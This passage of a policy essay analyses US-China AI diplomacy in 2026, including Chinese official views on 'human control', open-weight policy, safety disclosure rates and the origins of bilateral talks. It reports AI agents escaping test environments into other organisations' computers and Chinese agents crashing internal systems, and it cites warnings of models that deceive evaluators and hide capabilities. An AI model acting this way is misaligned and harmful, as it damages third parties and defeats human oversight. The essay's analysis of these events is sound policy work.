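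Telling Trump that AI is even more important than he realises would therefore probably not help, since he already thinks it decides everything. He would have to believe that it could get out of hand, and he distrusts the people best placed to tell him. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would ruin them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and pointed out that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits. The companies could have these motives and still be right about the dangers, but the motives give Trump an easy reason to ignore their warnings.

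### What Chinese leaders mean by control

Two years after Chinese delegates in Geneva treated runaway AI as an academic question, Xi raised the subject himself. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. That month he said AI must always be under human control, and he repeated the point in Washington and Shenzhen.

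The phrase could mean that engineers must be able to stop any system they build. It could also mean that the Chinese state, rather than a foreign company or its own citizens, should decide what AI does.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, was more specific in a magazine article that September. He listed six risks and put regime security first, warning that hostile forces could use models that China does not control to spread false messages. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*, which draws on a Newsweek report, lists the other five as attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of sensitive data by foreign spies, restrictions on technology exports, challenges to social control, and the use of AI in war. None of the six is an AI system escaping its makers' control. Chen's job is to protect the regime, so other ministers might order the risks differently.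 But his list is better evidence of a senior official's worries than a general phrase in a speech.

Some official documents do take loss of control seriously. China's latest AI safety framework warns of models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. It places no binding duties on developers based on their models' capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control, but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. Officials who share that view can sincerely call for human control without seeing an urgent need to make concessions for it. They might change their minds if they came to expect superintelligence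 within a few years, as Kokotajlo does.

People who are more worried have ways to reach the leadership. In February 2025 several institutions formed a network that represents China in international discussions of AI safety and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). Just before Trump's visit in May 2026, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks cited Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. These worries have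 reached people close to power, though that doesn't show that Xi shares them.

China's policy on open models may be a better guide to what its leaders believe. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall them. Xi endorsed "open source and openness" in Shanghai, and during the conference Alibaba announced that its next model would be open. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian security institute ASPI, cites estimates that a Chinese laboratory might then have been as little as four months from a model like Mythos. If China's leaders let a company publish such a model with those abilities intact, it would be hard to believe that they greatly feared them. However, the newsletter warns that Xi's slogan is broader than a promise to release weights. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major security incident could turn the government against open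 releases.

### Applications, by choice or necessity

China's official strategy is to use AI in factories, robots and public services, whereas the large American companies are racing to build AI that can do any intellectual task. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races". If China has chosen this path freely, it has less to gain from superintelligence and might agree to forgo it for little in return.

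Remler doubts that Chinese laboratories chose to focus on applications, and has pointed to their complaints about a shortage of compute. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the companies are also short of money. In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Some Americans suspect that the talk of applications hides a secret programme, though the newspaper found that most insiders take the Chinese government's guidance to companies at face value.

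China's focus on AI applications may be both a choice and a necessity, since a government that lacks the chips to compete at the frontier has good reason to prefer applications and to call that preference a strategy. The reason matters for a future agreement. If China's restraint comes from a lack of chips, a promise not to build superintelligence would restrict it little now and more each year as its chip industry improves. That suggests asking for the promise early, though Chinese officials might see the offer as another version of the 1963 test ban, which China denounced as an attempt to preserve the existing powers' nuclear monopoly.

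China might also race without wanting superintelligence. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said in September that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He does not speak for the government, but even if China's leaders cared only about using AI in factories, the fear he describes would give them a reason to keep up with American developers.

### Research and testing in China

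Concordia AI found that the number of monthly papers on frontier safety rose 60 percent in ten months. That is fast growth, but papers on AI in general may have increased too, and the figure doesn't show whether safety took a larger share. On safety reporting, Concordia found that five of the ten leading developers passed.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose work The Indian Express also reports, reached a harsher result. Of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, it could match published safety results to 31, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had results available by launch. The two findings are compatible because Concordia gave a developer credit for a single disclosure in a year, while SemiAnalysis counted every model, including many from years when the subject got less attention. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, and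 SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes the modest amount of AI safety work in China more to a lack of money than to a lack of concern. Chinese law makes it difficult for donors to support independent organisations, so safety research depends heavily on the state. If that is right, the amount of work reveals little about how worried Chinese researchers are and more about their government, which could fund much more of it.

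### The agents that broke out

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* attributes this to badly designed tests that let capable agents do things their developers had not intended. The incidents were small examples of loss of control for anyone who had thought it too abstract to discuss.

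All these agents, however, belonged to American companies. Center told WVIA that the companies' warnings should also alarm China about its own developers, who are only a few months behind, but he suspected that the Chinese government might see a commercial opening instead.

Chinese companies have not admitted to anything comparable. Colville reviewed their technical papers in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* and found agents that had exploited network access and sometimes crashed a company's internal systems, but none that had broken out of a properly secured test environment. There may have been no such case, but Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, not the public, so the leadership may know of cases that outsiders don't and be more worried than its public statements suggest.

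That secrecy is also a problem for the incident channel, which is useful only if a government admits to an accident. Schaefer thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would withhold information about a serious AI incident.

### How much did fear change?

The United States and China began 2026 with no official dialogue on AI. By the end of the year they had a dialogue and a promised incident channel, but no limits on what either country may build. Alarm about AI rose sharply over the same months, so 2026 is a partial test of whether higher stakes bring rivals together. The order of events helps show how much of the change the alarm explains.

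| 2026 | Alarm and politics | US-China talks |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos | Quiet discussion of an emergency channel follows |
| May | The White House considers reviewing new models | The presidents agree to hold a dialogue |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Xi calls publicly for human control of AI |
| September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and Trump refuses | The dialogue meets; the presidents promise an incident channel |
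| November | Republicans suffer setbacks in the midterm elections | Xi repeats his call; Trump promises "joint guardrails" |

The break-ins can't explain the dialogue, because the presidents had agreed to it two months earlier. They better explain the incident channel, and Bessent's list of subjects included agents that nobody can control. But the Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister already seemed serious about an emergency line for AI at Woodside in 2023. The summer's incidents probably gave both governments a concrete reason to promise something they had been discussing.

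The evidence that Mythos changed American policy is stronger, since Sullivan had found the incoming Trump team uninterested in talks and saw the change within weeks of the model's appearance. But the thaw in trade relations may also have contributed. The two countries reached a truce in Busan in October 2025, and by April Bessent expected Trump and Xi to meet four times in 2026. He told the Wall Street Journal that the stakes at the Beijing summit were "not that high" because officials settle everything beforehand. Presidents who meet so often need something to announce, and agreeing to a dialogue on AI commits them to very little.

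The Indian Express' *Trump-Xi bonhomie can’t paper over tensions* emphasises the leaders' friendship and their troubles at home. Trump had a war in Iran and an election to worry about, while Xi had a slowing economy and a party congress the following year, so a quiet relationship suited both. This explains why they kept meeting better than why they discussed AI. They had also got on well in Busan, but that meeting produced no AI dialogue. The truce probably made the meetings possible, and Mythos gave the Americans a reason to put AI on the agenda.

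Bessent instead says China agreed to talk because the United States was ahead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading. The US lead can't by itself explain why talks resumed in 2026, because China was also behind in 2023, when it wanted a channel, and in 2025, when the two governments held no talks on AI. Mythos may, however, have made the lead harder for Chinese officials to ignore. The lead may better explain why Trump felt safe enough to agree, as Kyle Chan argued.

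American voters may also have mattered. Trump promised joint guardrails less than three weeks after his party's setbacks in the midterms. An NBC News poll found that 70 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026), and CSIS says that large majorities want the federal government to regulate AI even if that slows innovation. But the NBC result is not evidence that Americans want a deal with China, because someone who fears that China will win the race could also be more concerned than excited. Kimmel's poll asked about cooperation with China, but only 13 people took part. Electoral pressure also affects only the US government.

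Fear seems to have had the most effect when the danger came from somebody else, as in Bessent's plan to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Neither Trump nor Xi has said that his own country's AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping it, so the events of 2026 don't show what either leader would do if he believed that. Small accidents did not convince Trump, who called the warnings a hoax after American AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.
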